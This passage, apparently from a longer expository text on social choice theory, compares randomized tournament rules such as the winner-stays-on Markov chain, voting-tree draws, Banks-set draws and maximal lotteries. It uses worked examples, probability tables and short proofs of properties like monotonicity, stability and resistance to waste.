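The sixth rule is based on a process that never ends. One team holds the title, and in every round the official draws a challenger at random from all the others. If the challenger beat the holder in the tournament, it takes the title. This is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The rule sets each team's chance equal to the share of rounds in which it holds the title in the long run. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, credit the idea to Jean-François Laslier, who pictured players at a table-tennis table, and trace its roots to work by Daniels in 1969 and by Moon and Pullman in 1970.

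Nobody has to simulate the chain to find these shares. In the long run, a team must gain the title as often as it loses it. It loses the title when the challenger is one of the teams that beat it, and gains the title by challenging a holder that it beat. All challengers are equally likely, so for every team x

$$(\text{defeats of } x)\cdot p_x = \text{sum of } p_y \text{ over the teams } y \text{ that } x \text{ beat}.$$

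In the example this gives $p_a = p_b + p_d$, $p_b = p_c + p_d$, $2p_c = p_a$ and $2p_d = p_c$. For every round that d holds the title, c holds it for two, b for three and a for four, so the shares of a, b, c and d are 4/10, 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10.

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Cycle Rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Iterative Condorcet Rule | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Randomized Voting Caterpillar | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
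| Randomized Single Elimination Bracket | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomized Death Match | 1/2 | 5/18 | 1/6 | 1/18 |
| Winner-stays-on Markov chain | 2/5 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 1/10 |

Counting wins and the maximal lottery both leave a and b level, but five of these six rules put a ahead.

### Why the title never leaves the top cycle

A team outside the top cycle lost to every team inside it, so it can never eliminate a member of the top cycle in the Bracket or in Death Match. Members can eliminate each other, but the last one left beats every remaining outsider and wins. Under the Iterative Condorcet Rule, the official may remove members of the top cycle at random. Once only one member remains, it has beaten everyone still in the pool, so the procedure stops then, if it has not already.

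In the Caterpillar and the Markov chain, a member of the top cycle that holds the title can lose it only to another member. Every team gets a turn in the Caterpillar, so a member of the top cycle must hold the title by the end. An outsider may start as champion in the Markov chain, but a member of the top cycle will eventually challenge and beat it. Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky prove in *A New Perspective on Implementation by Voting Trees* that the shares converge to the same values whichever team starts as champion, and that the teams with a positive share are exactly the members of the top cycle.

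All these rules except the Bracket give every member of the top cycle some chance of winning. This follows from a classical theorem that the members of any top cycle with more than one team can be arranged in a circle so that each beat the next. In the example, one such circle is d, c, a, b and back to d. Team d wins the Caterpillar if the teams enter in the order b, a, c, d, because each newcomer beats the champion. It wins Death Match if a eliminates b, then c eliminates a, then d eliminates c. It wins under the Iterative Condorcet Rule if b is removed and then a. The same method works for any member of any top cycle, provided that teams outside the top cycle enter first in the Caterpillar and are eliminated first in Death Match.

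The Bracket gives fewer teams a chance because the champion must win several matches, two in a four-team knockout and three in an eight-team one. In the example, c has only one win, so it cannot become champion under any draw. This is harsh, because no other team covers c and a maximal lottery gives it the same chance as a and b.

### Why the odds differ so much

The top cycle determines only which teams are eligible. Their odds depend on which match results the procedure uses and how many wins a champion needs. Team c, whose only win was over a, is the clearest example. In the Caterpillar, that win is enough whenever c comes last. In Death Match, c must also avoid b and d until both are eliminated, which happens less often than c coming last in the Caterpillar.

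The gap widens in larger fields. Schneider and colleagues describe a tournament with a star that beats everyone except one nemesis, which beats only the star. The other teams are ranked, and each beats all those ranked below it. The running example is the four-team version, with a as the star, c as the nemesis, and b ranked above d. With eight teams, the star has six wins and the nemesis has one, but the top cycle still contains every team, so the Top Cycle Rule gives each a 1/8 chance.

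Under the Iterative Condorcet Rule, the star wins if the official removes the nemesis before the star, unless every other team has already gone. The chance of this is 27/56, or about 48%. The Caterpillar gives the star the same chance. If the nemesis enters after the star, it knocks the star out, and if it enters earlier, another team has almost always knocked it out before the star arrives. With a hundred teams, the star's chance would still be just under one half, which seems low for a team with 98 wins.

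The star has a much better chance under Death Match and the Bracket, because the nemesis has to survive long enough to meet it and almost any other team can knock the nemesis out. In Death Match with n teams, the star wins with probability 1 − 2/n, which is 3/4 for eight teams. In the Bracket with eight teams, the nemesis can stop the star only if the draw pairs them in the first round. This happens with probability 1/7, so the star wins with probability 6/7.

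In the Markov chain, the star loses the title only to the nemesis, which is one of its seven possible challengers. Once the star has lost the title, it is the challenger one time in seven, and it wins the title back unless the nemesis is champion. The star is therefore champion just under half the time (6/13).

The chances of the nemesis vary even more in relative terms. It wins with probability 1/8 in the Caterpillar, where it has to enter last, 1/13 in the Markov chain, 1/28 in Death Match and under the Iterative Condorcet Rule, and 0 in the Bracket. A maximal lottery gives it 1/3, the same as the star and the best of the other six teams. Someone who thinks six wins should count for far more than one will prefer the Bracket or Death Match here, but respect for the head-to-head result is a reason to choose the maximal lottery.

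### Counting reigns instead of rounds

The winner-stays-on chain is related to Google's PageRank, which scores a web page by how often a random surfer who keeps following links would visit it. *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution* (Brandt and Fischer, 2007) applies the same calculation to match results, moving repeatedly from the current team to a random team that beat it. The web version also lets the surfer occasionally jump to an arbitrary page, which would give teams outside the top cycle a positive score. Brandt and Fischer therefore take the limit as the probability of a jump approaches zero, so that only teams in the top cycle keep a positive score.

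PageRank moves to a different team at every step, while a champion in the winner-stays-on chain often defends its title. PageRank scores therefore reflect how many reigns each team has, but not how long they last. In the running example, the scores are 4/13 for a, 3/13 for b, 4/13 for c and 2/13 for d. Teams a and c tie because a can lose the title only to c, so every reign of a leads to a reign of c. But a random challenger beats team a with probability 1/3 and team c with probability 2/3. Reigns therefore last three rounds on average for team a and one and a half for team c, which makes a's share of rounds twice c's.

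The choice between time in office and PageRank can change which team ranks first. Brandt and Fischer mention a five-team tournament in which no team ranks first on both measures. Time in office seems better for choosing a champion, since PageRank gives no credit for a successful defence. Similar scores are also used outside tournaments. *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments* (Slutzki and Volij, 2002) characterises two scoring methods by their formal properties, and variants of those methods rank web pages and academic journals.

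### Covered teams can win

Membership of the top cycle is a weak requirement. In the example, team d meets it even though b covers d. Five of the rules give every member of the top cycle a chance of winning, and d's chance under them ranges from 1/18 in Death Match to 1/4 under the Top Cycle Rule. A supporter of b could fairly object to d having any chance.

The Markov chain at least guarantees that a covered team has a smaller chance than the team that covers it. Suppose y covers x, and x has L defeats. Team y beat x and everyone x beat, so y has at most L − 1 defeats. Putting this into the balance equation gives

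$$(L-1)\,p_y \;\ge\; L\,p_x + p_x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_y \;\ge\; \frac{L+1}{L-1}\,p_x \quad (L \ge 2).$$

In the example, d has two defeats, so b's share must be at least three times d's, and it is exactly three times. The guarantee weakens as the number of defeats grows. If x has ten defeats, y's share need only be 22% larger than x's. The Top Cycle Rule offers no such guarantee, since it gives b and d equal shares.

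The Bracket gives d no chance in the four-team example, because a covered team can never win a four-team knockout. It would need two wins, so the team that covers it would have three, and that undefeated team would win the knockout instead. This is no longer true once a fifth team, e, joins the league and loses to everybody. The knockout now has eight places, three of them byes. Suppose a, b and c land in the same half of the draw, with a drawn against b, and c against e. Then a beats b, c beats e, c beats a, and d, which reaches the final on byes, beats c.

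Over all the draws, the chances of winning are 58/105 for a, 31/105 for b, 12/105 for c and 4/105 for d. Adding a hopeless team has cut a's chance from 67% to 55% and given c and d a chance they didn't have before. The other five rules avoid this, because outsiders never affect which members of the top cycle meet, or with what probability. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) calls this property *dominant sub-tournament consistency*, which requires that adding teams that lose to all the original ones leaves the original teams' chances unchanged.

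A covered team can win even when there are no byes. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues give an eight-team example in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019). The covered team, t, beat only x, y and z, while s beat all three and t as well. The remaining teams p, q and r all beat s, but y beat p, and z beat both q and r. If the draw pairs t with x and y with p in one half, and z with q and r with s in the other, then r eliminates s in the first round, z beats r, and t wins the title by beating x, y and z in turn. At least two of the 315 possible draws for eight teams make t the winner, whatever the results of the matches not specified here. The chance of such a draw may be small, but a rule meant to exclude covered teams must give t a chance of zero.

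### One universe for each ordering

The Caterpillar, the Bracket and the Iterative Condorcet Rule use chance only to order the teams. The recorded results then determine the winner. Kruger and Airiau build a general method on this in *Refinements and randomised versions of some tournament solutions*. They treat each ordering of the teams as a *parallel universe* with one winner, and define a team's probability as the share of universes in which it wins.

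The definition starts from a *voting tree*, a fixed schedule of matches in which the winner of each match moves up towards the root. The Caterpillar comes from what Kruger and Airiau call the simple tree, and the Bracket from the balanced tree. They also show how to write the Iterative Condorcet Rule as a tree, with the same teams appearing at several places. If w(σ) is the winner when the teams fill the tree in the order σ, then with n teams

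$$p_x = \frac{\text{number of orderings } \sigma \text{ with } w(\sigma) = x}{n!}.$$

Four teams have 24 orderings. In the running example, a, b, c and d win under 10, 6, 6 and 2 of them with the simple tree, 10, 8, 4 and 2 with the iterative Condorcet tree, and 16, 8, 0 and 0 with the balanced tree. Dividing by 24 gives the chances in the table. The set-valued version of this idea ignores the counts and returns every team that wins under at least one ordering. The simple tree and the iterative Condorcet tree then produce the same set, the top cycle, so only the counts distinguish them.

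An official who only needs a champion can shuffle the teams once and follow the schedule, even though a league of twenty has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Dividing prize money is harder because it requires the probabilities, which Kruger and Airiau suggest estimating by sampling orderings at random.

#### Winning a match never hurts

Kruger and Airiau prove that if a tree is monotone in every universe, the resulting probabilities are monotone too. This is because an extra win that never makes x lose the title under any ordering can't reduce the number of orderings in which x is champion.

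For the Caterpillar and the Bracket, we can easily check that an extra win never hurts a team by looking at each outcome of the random draw separately. A single defeat eliminates a team, so if x won the title, it never met a team that had beaten it in the round robin. Changing one of x's defeats into a win therefore changes none of the matches x played to win the title. The same argument works for Death Match if we imagine that the official shuffles all possible pairs in advance and skips those with an eliminated team. For the iterative Condorcet tree, once the order of removal is fixed, an extra win can only make x the unbeaten survivor sooner, and it can't help any other team become the unbeaten survivor before x.

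Monotonicity can fail when a schedule lets a team return after a defeat. Kruger and Airiau give a small example, relabelled here to match the running example. Team d meets a, the winner meets b, the winner of that match meets c, and d then returns to play the last winner. With the recorded results, a beats d and b, c beats a, and d beats c to take the title. If d had beaten a, it would have missed the title, because it would have met b next and lost, and b would then have beaten c and d. The iterative Condorcet tree also repeats teams, so its monotonicity needed a separate proof.

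The same counts can also be used in a much less random rule, which gives the title to the team that wins in the most universes. Kruger and Airiau tested this rule on the six-team tournaments whose top cycle contains every team. With the simple tree, it picks a single winner in all but two of them, whereas counting wins leaves a tie for first place in 16. They could not settle whether the rule is monotone. Adding a win for x cannot lower x's count, but it might raise another team's count by more.

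#### What stability covers

Kruger and Airiau also prove that the simple tree and the iterative Condorcet tree give *stable* probabilities. Suppose two groups of teams overlap. If a stable rule gives the same odds for each group, and only teams in both groups have any chance, it must give those odds for the combined field too. Conversely, if only teams in both groups have any chance in the combined field, the rule must give each group on its own the same odds as the combined field.

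To prove this, suppose the odds agree in both groups. The groups then have the same top cycle, because these two rules give a chance to every member of the top cycle and nobody else. Its members beat everyone else in either group, so they also form the top cycle of the combined field. Adding outsiders anywhere in an ordering doesn't change who wins, so each ordering of the top cycle keeps its winner and the shares stay the same. The balanced tree fails this test, as the five-team example with e shows.

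Stability, though, only keeps the odds fixed when teams with no chance join or leave. The odds can change when a team with even a small chance withdraws. If d withdraws from the running example, the remaining three teams form a circle, so each has a 1/3 chance under every rule in the table. In the Caterpillar, a's chance then falls from 5/12 to 1/3, even though a beat d and d had only a 1/12 chance. A maximal lottery gives a, b and c 1/3 each whether or not d takes part.

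## How can the winner be drawn from the Banks set?

Five of the six rules built on the top cycle can give the title to d in the running example, even though b covers d. A maximal lottery never does this, but an official needs a linear program to find its probabilities. Drawing the winner from the *Banks set* also excludes every covered team, and the draw can be simple enough to carry out in front of a crowd.

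### Groups without a cycle

A group of teams is cycle-free if no members beat each other in a circle. Its members then have a ranking in which each team beat all those below it, and the top team heads the group. A team belongs to the Banks set if it heads some cycle-free group and no outside team beat every member of that group. Without the condition on outside teams, every team would belong to the Banks set, since each team heads the group that contains only itself.

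| Team | Largest cycle-free group it heads | Outsider that beat the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | a, b, d | none (c lost to b and d) |
| **b** | b, d, c | none (a lost to c) |
| **c** | c, a | none (b and d lost to a) |
| **d** | d, c | b |

So the Banks set of the running example is {a, b, c}.

No covered team belongs to the Banks set. A group headed by x contains only x and teams that x beat, so any team that covers x beat the whole group. Miller, Grofman and Feld give this proof in *The structure of the Banks set* (1990). They also report that the Banks set and the uncovered set are identical whenever the top cycle has at most six teams.

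With seven teams, the uncovered set and the Banks set can differ. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, relabelled here, team t beat u, v and w, which beat one another in a cycle, and lost to x, y and z. Team x lost to u but beat v and w, y lost to v but beat u and w, and z lost to w but beat u and v. Team t is uncovered because each team that beat it lost to a team that t beat. But t is not in the Banks set, because a cycle-free group headed by t can include at most two of u, v and w, and at least one of x, y and z beat every team in any such group. For example, x beat every team in the group of t, v and w.

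Reversing the match between u and w would break the circle. Team t could then head a group containing u, v and w, and no team beat all four, so t would join the Banks set. A supporter of x might find it strange that the match between u and w, both outside the Banks set, decides whether t has a chance of winning.

### Voting with an eye on the next vote

The Banks set comes from the study of committee voting. Under the *amendment procedure*, a committee votes between two options, then between the winner and a third, and so on, with the status quo often entering last. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, the procedure is the Caterpillar with a fixed line-up. In *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, Banks (1985) asked which options can win if the voters know each other's preferences and look ahead.

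Take the three voters from the running example, with rankings a-b-d-c, b-d-c-a and c-a-b-d, and suppose that only a, b and c are on the agenda. The first vote is between a and b, and the winner faces the status quo, c. Two of the three voters prefer a to b. But a would lose to c, whereas b would beat c, so the first vote is in effect a choice between c and b. The first voter prefers b to c, so she votes for b even though a is her favourite. The second voter also votes for b, which wins the first vote and then beats c.

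In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a way to find this result without working through every possible vote. Their method goes through the agenda backwards. The option that enters last becomes the first leader, and an earlier option takes the lead only if it beats *every* leader so far. In the example, c leads first, a cannot take the lead because it lost to c, and b then takes it. Nicholas Miller had shown in 1980 that the winner of such a strategic vote is always uncovered. Banks proved that the options that can win under some agenda are exactly those in what is now called the Banks set.

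Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990) noticed in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* that the same steps describe a committee that votes honestly and remembers its earlier decisions. It considers proposals one at a time and adopts a new one only if a majority prefers it to the current decision and to every earlier decision. Reversing the order of proposals turns one process into the other.

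### Equal chances are hard to arrange

The most obvious way to draw from the Banks set is to give every member the same chance. In the running example this gives a, b and c 1/3 each, as a maximal lottery does. But the organisers would first need to know the whole set, and Woeginger (2003) proved in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize* that deciding whether a given team belongs to it is *NP-complete*. This means that anyone given a suitable group can check it quickly, but a fast method of deciding whether such a group exists would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

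Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2007), in *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard*, give a simpler proof. They start from a well-known hard puzzle: a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, where some statements contradict others. Can all the conditions hold at once? The proof turns the puzzle into a tournament:

- A special team s beat a team for every statement in every condition.
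- Each condition has a guard, which beat s and every statement team except the three in its own condition. To head a group that no guard beat as a whole, s must include a statement from each condition.
- Between the conditions stand separating teams, each with a guard of its own, so s must include all of them too. Any two contradictory statements form a cycle with a separating team between them.

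Team s is therefore in the Banks set exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Brandt and colleagues report that the problem stays NP-complete even for majority votes with five voters.

This hardly matters for an ordinary league, because twenty teams form about a million groups and a computer can check them all. A hundred options form about 10³⁰ groups, which is too many to check one by one.

There is probably no fast way to draw each member of the Banks set with equal probability without first finding the set, because repeating such a draw would quickly and almost certainly reveal which teams are members. With twenty teams, each member would have at least a one in twenty chance of being drawn each time, so the probability of missing a given member in 200 draws would be below 0.004%.

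### A random order is enough

Finding *some* member of the Banks set is easy. Hudry (2004), in *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"*, pointed out that it takes time proportional only to the size of the tournament. The official uses the same method as the committee with a long memory. He goes through the teams in any order, a team takes the lead only if it beat every earlier leader, and the last leader wins.

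The leaders form a cycle-free group with the winner at its head. No other team can have beaten the whole group, because such a team would have taken the lead when its turn came. So the winner is always in the Banks set. Every member of the set can win, for example if the teams in the group it heads come first in the order, from the bottom of the group to the top.

Shuffling the teams first turns this into a probabilistic rule. It differs from the Caterpillar only in that, to take the lead, a newcomer must have beaten every earlier leader, not just the current one. With the order b, a, c, d, d wins under the Caterpillar, but a wins under the random-order Banks draw because c lost to b, and d lost to both b and a.

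In the running example, the first team in the order settles everything:

| First team | What happens next | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | Only c beat a, so c takes the lead and keeps it | c |
| **b** | Only a beat b, so a takes the lead and keeps it | a |
| **c** | Team a is shut out, and b takes the lead either from c or from d | b |
| **d** | Team c is shut out, and a takes the lead either from d or from b | a |

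Each team comes first with probability 1/4, so a, b, c and d win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Kruger and Airiau list all 24 orderings and find the same split, with the four teams winning in 12, 6, 6 and 0 of them.

The draw rewards strong teams more than an equal draw would. In the eight-team tournament with a star that lost only to its nemesis, the Banks set contains the star, the nemesis and the best of the other six. The nemesis wins if the star comes first in the order, the best of the others wins if the nemesis comes first, and the star wins otherwise. The star therefore wins with probability 3/4, and the other two with probability 1/8 each. With n teams, the star's chance is 1 − 2/n, the same as in Randomized Death Match. An equal draw from the Banks set would give each of the three teams 1/3, as a maximal lottery does. The random order therefore suits someone who wants extra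 wins to count but covered teams to have no chance.

### A team with no chance can change the odds

Kruger and Airiau prove that the random-order draw is monotone. Suppose x wins under some order, and one of its defeats, against y, becomes a win. Before the change, x beat every earlier leader, so y was not one of them. If y comes after x, it cannot take the lead because it has now lost to x. Nothing else changes, so x still wins under that order, and the number of orders under which x wins cannot fall.

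They also show that the draw fails two other conditions. The first concerns *clones*, teams with identical results against everyone outside their own group. A rule is *composition-consistent* if it treats such a group as a single team and then divides that team's chance as if the clones had played a tournament of their own. In the running example, b and d are clones, since both lost to a and beat c. Treated as one team, they form a circle with a and c, so the pair should get 1/3, all of it going to b, which beat d. But the random-order draw gives a 1/2 and the pair only 1/4. The result between b and d doesn't affect the chances of a and c, though. If d had beaten b, b and d would have swapped chances.

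The draw also fails stability, which would require the odds to stay the same when a team with no chance joins or leaves. Team d has no chance in the running example, but if it withdraws, a's chance drops from 1/2 to 1/3. When d comes first, c cannot win because it lost to d, and a takes the title instead. In the Caterpillar, d's withdrawal also changed the odds, but d could win there. Here a team with no chance of winning affects who does, which is harder to justify to c's supporters.

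Adding a team can even give a chance to another team that had none. Brandt and colleagues use a five-team example from Thomas Schwartz, which adds to the running example a team e that beat b and lost to everyone else. Team e is not in the Banks set, but adding it brings d in. Team d now heads the cycle-free group d, c, e, and b does not beat the whole group because it lost to e. Working through the orders gives a, b, c and d chances of 7/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 1/15. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c 1/3 each, with or without d and e.

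### King of the Hill

Schvartzman and colleagues designed the rule *Randomized King of the Hill* to exclude covered teams. In each round, if one remaining team beat all the others that remain, it wins. Otherwise, the official draws a remaining team at random, called the "prince", and removes it along with every team it beat. They prove that a team can win if and only if it is in the Banks set.

When no team is undefeated, the first prince cannot win, because it is removed immediately and a team that beat it stays. In the running example, drawing a removes a, b and d, so c wins. Drawing b leaves only a, so a wins. Drawing c leaves b and d, and b wins because it beat d. Drawing d leaves a and b, and a wins because it beat b. These are the same four outcomes as in the random-order draw.

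Schvartzman and colleagues remark that their procedure and Hudry's have the same possible winners. One can also show with a short argument that, if the order is random, each player's odds of winning are the same under both procedures in every tournament.

Under King of the Hill, the teams that remain after some number of princes are those that beat every prince so far, and each is equally likely to be the next prince. In the random-order draw, after the same teams have led, the next leader is whichever team comes first in the order among those that beat every leader so far. None of these candidates has had its turn yet, or it would already have led. Swapping any two of them in the order would therefore not change the earlier leaders, so each is equally likely to come first. Both procedures also start with a random team, so a team's chance of winning is the same under both. Stopping early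 makes no difference, because a team that beat all the other remaining teams would win anyway.

If R is the set of teams still in contention and $R_y$ is the set of those that beat y, the chance of x under either procedure is

$$P_R(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{y \in R} P_{R_y}(x),$$

where y wins if $R_y$ is empty. For a small league this is much quicker than listing every order. In general, though, finding the exact chances is at least as hard as finding the Banks set, since a team belongs to the set exactly when its chance is above zero. Simulation may not reveal the whole set either, because some members may win under so few orders that they never turn up. An official can therefore draw a champion quickly from a very long list without being able to announce the odds beforehand.

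Because the two procedures are equivalent, any result proved about one also holds for the other. King of the Hill is therefore neither composition-consistent nor stable, and two colluding teams can gain at most 1/3 under the random-order draw.

### When the maximal lottery picks from other teams

The bipartisan set consists of the teams that have a positive probability of winning under the maximal lottery. Like the Banks set, it lies inside the uncovered set. The two sets are the same in the running example, but in Schwartz's five-team tournament the bipartisan set contains only a, b and c, while the Banks set also contains d. *Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions* (Brandt, Dau and Seedig, 2015) gives the first known tournament in which each set has a member that the other lacks.

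In *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, Brandt and Grundbacher (2023) constructed a tournament of 36 teams in which the two sets have no team in common, settling a question that had been open for decades. Nine of the teams form three trios. The teams within each trio beat each other in a cycle, and so do the trios themselves, so each of the nine beat four of the others and lost to four. The largest cycle-free groups among the nine have four members, and there are 27 such groups. For each group, an outside team beat all four members and lost to the other five of the nine.

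If each of the nine teams is drawn with probability 1/9, the drawn team beats any given outsider with probability 5/9 and loses to it with probability 4/9. This is therefore the maximal lottery, and it gives the 27 outsiders no chance. But none of the nine is in the Banks set, because for every cycle-free group that one of them could head, some outsider beats every team in the group. The difficult part was arranging the other matches so that this also holds for groups that include outsiders. All 27 outsiders are in the Banks set. The tournament's symmetries can carry any outsider to any other, so the random-order draw gives each a chance of 1/27.

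The Banks set is hard to defend in this tournament, because each of the nine teams it excludes has 19 wins and each of the 27 it includes has 17. Brandt and Grundbacher recall a smaller example, a 13-team tournament published by Hervé Moulin in 1986, in which no team with the most wins is in the Banks set. Olivier Hudry later proved that no such tournament has fewer teams. The smallest tournament in which the Banks set and the bipartisan set share no team has between 11 and 36 teams, so in a league of ten or fewer, at least one team can always win under both rules. Tournaments in which the two sets share no team should also be rare in large fields of evenly matched teams, because Fey proved that the Banks set almost always contains every team in such fields.

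## What changes when the size of each victory counts?

All the rules so far treat narrow and large wins alike. A maximal lottery can take the margin into account, because the game that defines it works with any payoffs as long as one player gains exactly what the other loses. If x beats y by 3, the player who named x could receive 1, 3, or something in between.

This family of lotteries goes back to Fishburn's *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984). Brandl, Brandt and Stricker describe it with a function τ that turns a margin of k into a payoff τ(k). The function must never fall as k grows, and it must be odd, meaning that τ(−k) = −τ(k), so that equal margins of victory and defeat give payoffs of equal size. Setting τ(1) = 1 fixes the unit. The *win-loss version* gives every victory a payoff of 1, whatever its size, and the *margin version* uses the margin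 itself as the payoff, so τ(k) = k.

In an election, the margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. In sport, a margin can come from several matches between the same two teams. If they meet three times, 2–1 is a margin of 1 and 3–0 is a margin of 3.

### Three teams and three margins

If two voters rank the candidates a-b-c, two rank them b-c-a and one ranks them c-a-b, then a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. Three teams could produce the same margins if each pair played three games. The win-loss version uses only who beats whom, which here forms a cycle, so it gives each candidate a probability of 1/3. The margin version gives a 3/5, and b and c 1/5 each.

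To see where these numbers come from, suppose that a beats b by r, b beats c by s, and c beats a by t, all positive. As before, no column of the payoff matrix may have a negative total:

$$t\,p_c \ge r\,p_b, \qquad r\,p_a \ge s\,p_c, \qquad s\,p_b \ge t\,p_a.$$

Multiplying the first condition by s, the third by r and the second by t gives a chain that ends where it began:

$$st\,p_c \;\ge\; rs\,p_b \;\ge\; rt\,p_a \;\ge\; st\,p_c.$$

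All the terms must therefore be equal, and

$$p_a = \frac{s}{r+s+t}, \qquad p_b = \frac{t}{r+s+t}, \qquad p_c = \frac{r}{r+s+t}.$$

Each team's chance is proportional to the margin between the *other two*, so a benefits from b's large win over c even though a didn't play in that match. This is because a player who always names b wins 3 whenever the lottery draws c and loses only 1 when it draws a, the one team that beat b. To keep that player from gaining on average, the lottery must draw a at least three times as often as c.

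For other members of the family, τ(r), τ(s) and τ(t) replace the margins. The steeper the function, the more a large margin matters:

| Payoff for a margin of k | Payoff for b's win over c | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| √k | 1.73 | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| k | 3 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| k³ | 27 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

In the Oakland school board race, the largest margin was between Resnick and Manigo, so the margin version would have given Hutchinson the best chance of winning, at 62%, compared with 33% for Manigo and 5% for Resnick.

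Brandl and colleagues use a more extreme case to argue that the win-loss version is too rigid. Of 100 voters, 49 rank the candidates c-a-b, 48 rank them a-b-c, and 3 rank them b-c-a. The majorities form a circle, so the win-loss version elects b with probability 1/3, although 97 voters prefer a to b. The margins are 94 for a over b, 2 for b over c and 4 for c over a, so the margin version gives c 94%, b 4% and a 2%. Most familiar voting rules would also elect c, though Borda's rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking, would elect a. The margin version also behaves oddly here, giving b twice the chance of a, because a's huge win over b benefits c.

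Counting margins doesn't always change the probabilities. In the three-voter election behind the running example, b beats d by 3 and every other margin is 1. Both versions give a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each, because b's larger win only weakens d, which already had probability 0.

### Two versions with no team in common

The two versions can disagree completely. Dutta and Laslier (1999), in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, gave a six-team example in which raising a single number, α, moves the title from one trio to another. The following results have this effect:

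| Team | Beat by 1 | Beat by α |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b, d, e | |
| **b** | c, e, f | |
| **c** | a, d, f | |
| **d** | e | b |
| **e** | f | c |
| **f** | d | a |

A lottery that draws a, b or c with equal chances has an average margin of 0 against each of those three. Since a and c each beat d by 1 and b loses to d by α, its average margin against d is (2 − α)/3, and the same holds against e and f. This lottery is therefore maximal when α is at most 2. A lottery that draws d, e or f with equal chances has an average margin of (α − 2)/3 against each of a, b and c, so it is maximal when α is at least 2. When α is 2, both lotteries are maximal, and so is any mixture of them.

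With three matches per pair, α can be 3. The win-loss version counts that 3 as 1 and gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each, while the margin version gives 1/3 each to d, e and f. Neither choice is absurd, because a, b and c each won most of their matches against three opponents, compared with two for d, e and f, but d, e and f each won 8 of their 15 matches overall, compared with 7 for a, b and c.

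In this example, the margin version also draws only covered teams, since a covers d, b covers e and c covers f on wins and losses alone. Its defenders can reply that d beat b 3–0, while a beat b only 2–1. The version of covering that takes margins into account excludes a team only if some opponent beat it and did at least as well, by margin, against every other team. Such complete disagreement between the win-loss and margin versions of the rule is very rare. Brandl and colleagues found only a handful of cases among millions of simulated elections.

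### Lotteries that every voter would exchange

A strong argument for using the full margin in elections concerns waste. A lottery is wasteful if some other lottery is better for at least one voter and worse for none. To apply this test, we need to know when a voter prefers one lottery to another, but she has only ranked the candidates.

A cautious way to compare lotteries is *stochastic dominance*. A voter prefers p to q if, wherever she draws a line in her ranking, p is at least as likely as q to elect someone above the line, and for some line more likely. Equivalently, p is better for her however strongly she feels about each candidate. Many pairs of lotteries can't be compared this way. A bolder method is *pairwise comparison*. If one candidate is drawn independently from each lottery, she prefers p when she is more likely to prefer the candidate from p than the candidate from q. Suppose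 she ranks a over b over c. Let p give a and c probability 1/2 each, and let q give b 2/3 and c 1/3. Neither lottery stochastically dominates the other, since p is more likely to elect her favourite and q is more likely to avoid her last choice. Under pairwise comparison she prefers p, because its candidate is better with probability 1/2 and worse with probability 1/3.

Brandl and colleagues prove that the margin version is never wasteful in either sense, and that every other version is wasteful in some elections, even in the cautious sense. The proof of the first half is short. A voter's gain from p over q is the probability that p gives her the better winner minus the probability that q does. The sum of these gains over all voters is the average payoff of p against q in the game with margins as payoffs. This payoff is never negative if p is a maximal lottery, but it would be negative if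 q were better for some voter and worse for none.

One might hope that some cleverer rule could avoid waste from wins and losses alone. With nine or more candidates and five, seven, or at least nine voters, none can, unless it favours certain names. The proof rests on one election that Brandl and colleagues found with the help of a computer. It adds g, h and i to the six candidates above:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
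|---|---|
| 1 | a, d, i, b, e, g, c, f, h |
| 2 | b, f, i, c, d, g, a, e, h |
| 3 | e, h, c, d, g, b, f, i, a |
| 4 | e, g, c, f, h, a, d, i, b |
| 5 | f, h, a, d, i, b, e, g, c |

Every candidate beats four others and loses to four. For any two candidates, we can rename all the candidates so that the first becomes the second and every result stays the same. For example, one such renaming turns a, b, c into e, f, d; d, e, f into g, h, i; and g, h, i into a, b, c. A rule that depends only on wins and losses, and not on names, must therefore give each candidate probability 1/9.

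Every voter ranks each of g, h and i directly below a different one of d, e and f. Voter 1, for example, has d just above i, e just above g, and f just above h, while voter 2 has f just above i, d just above g, and e just above h. If we take the 1/9 from each of g, h and i and give d, e and f 2/9 each, then on every ballot three shares of probability move up one place and none move down. All five voters therefore prefer the new lottery, however strongly they feel about the candidates.

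The proof applies to the win-loss maximal lottery and to the rules built on the top cycle and the Banks set, because none of them depends on names or margins. They therefore ignore the fact that d, e and f win many of their contests 4–1. The margin version of the maximal lottery gives each of these three a probability of 1/3, whether or not g, h and i take part.

It is unclear how much this matters. No candidate in the election is unanimously worse than another, so any winner drawn would be defensible. Every version of the maximal lottery excludes a candidate whom all voters rank below some other candidate, by the same argument that excludes covered teams. Brandl and colleagues found no wasteful win-loss lotteries in their simulations.

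### Voters who misreport their rankings

If there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter can gain by casting a false ballot under any version of the maximal lottery. Brandl and colleagues prove this for the bolder comparison, under which a gain is harder to rule out. Peyre and Hoang had already shown it for the win-loss version.

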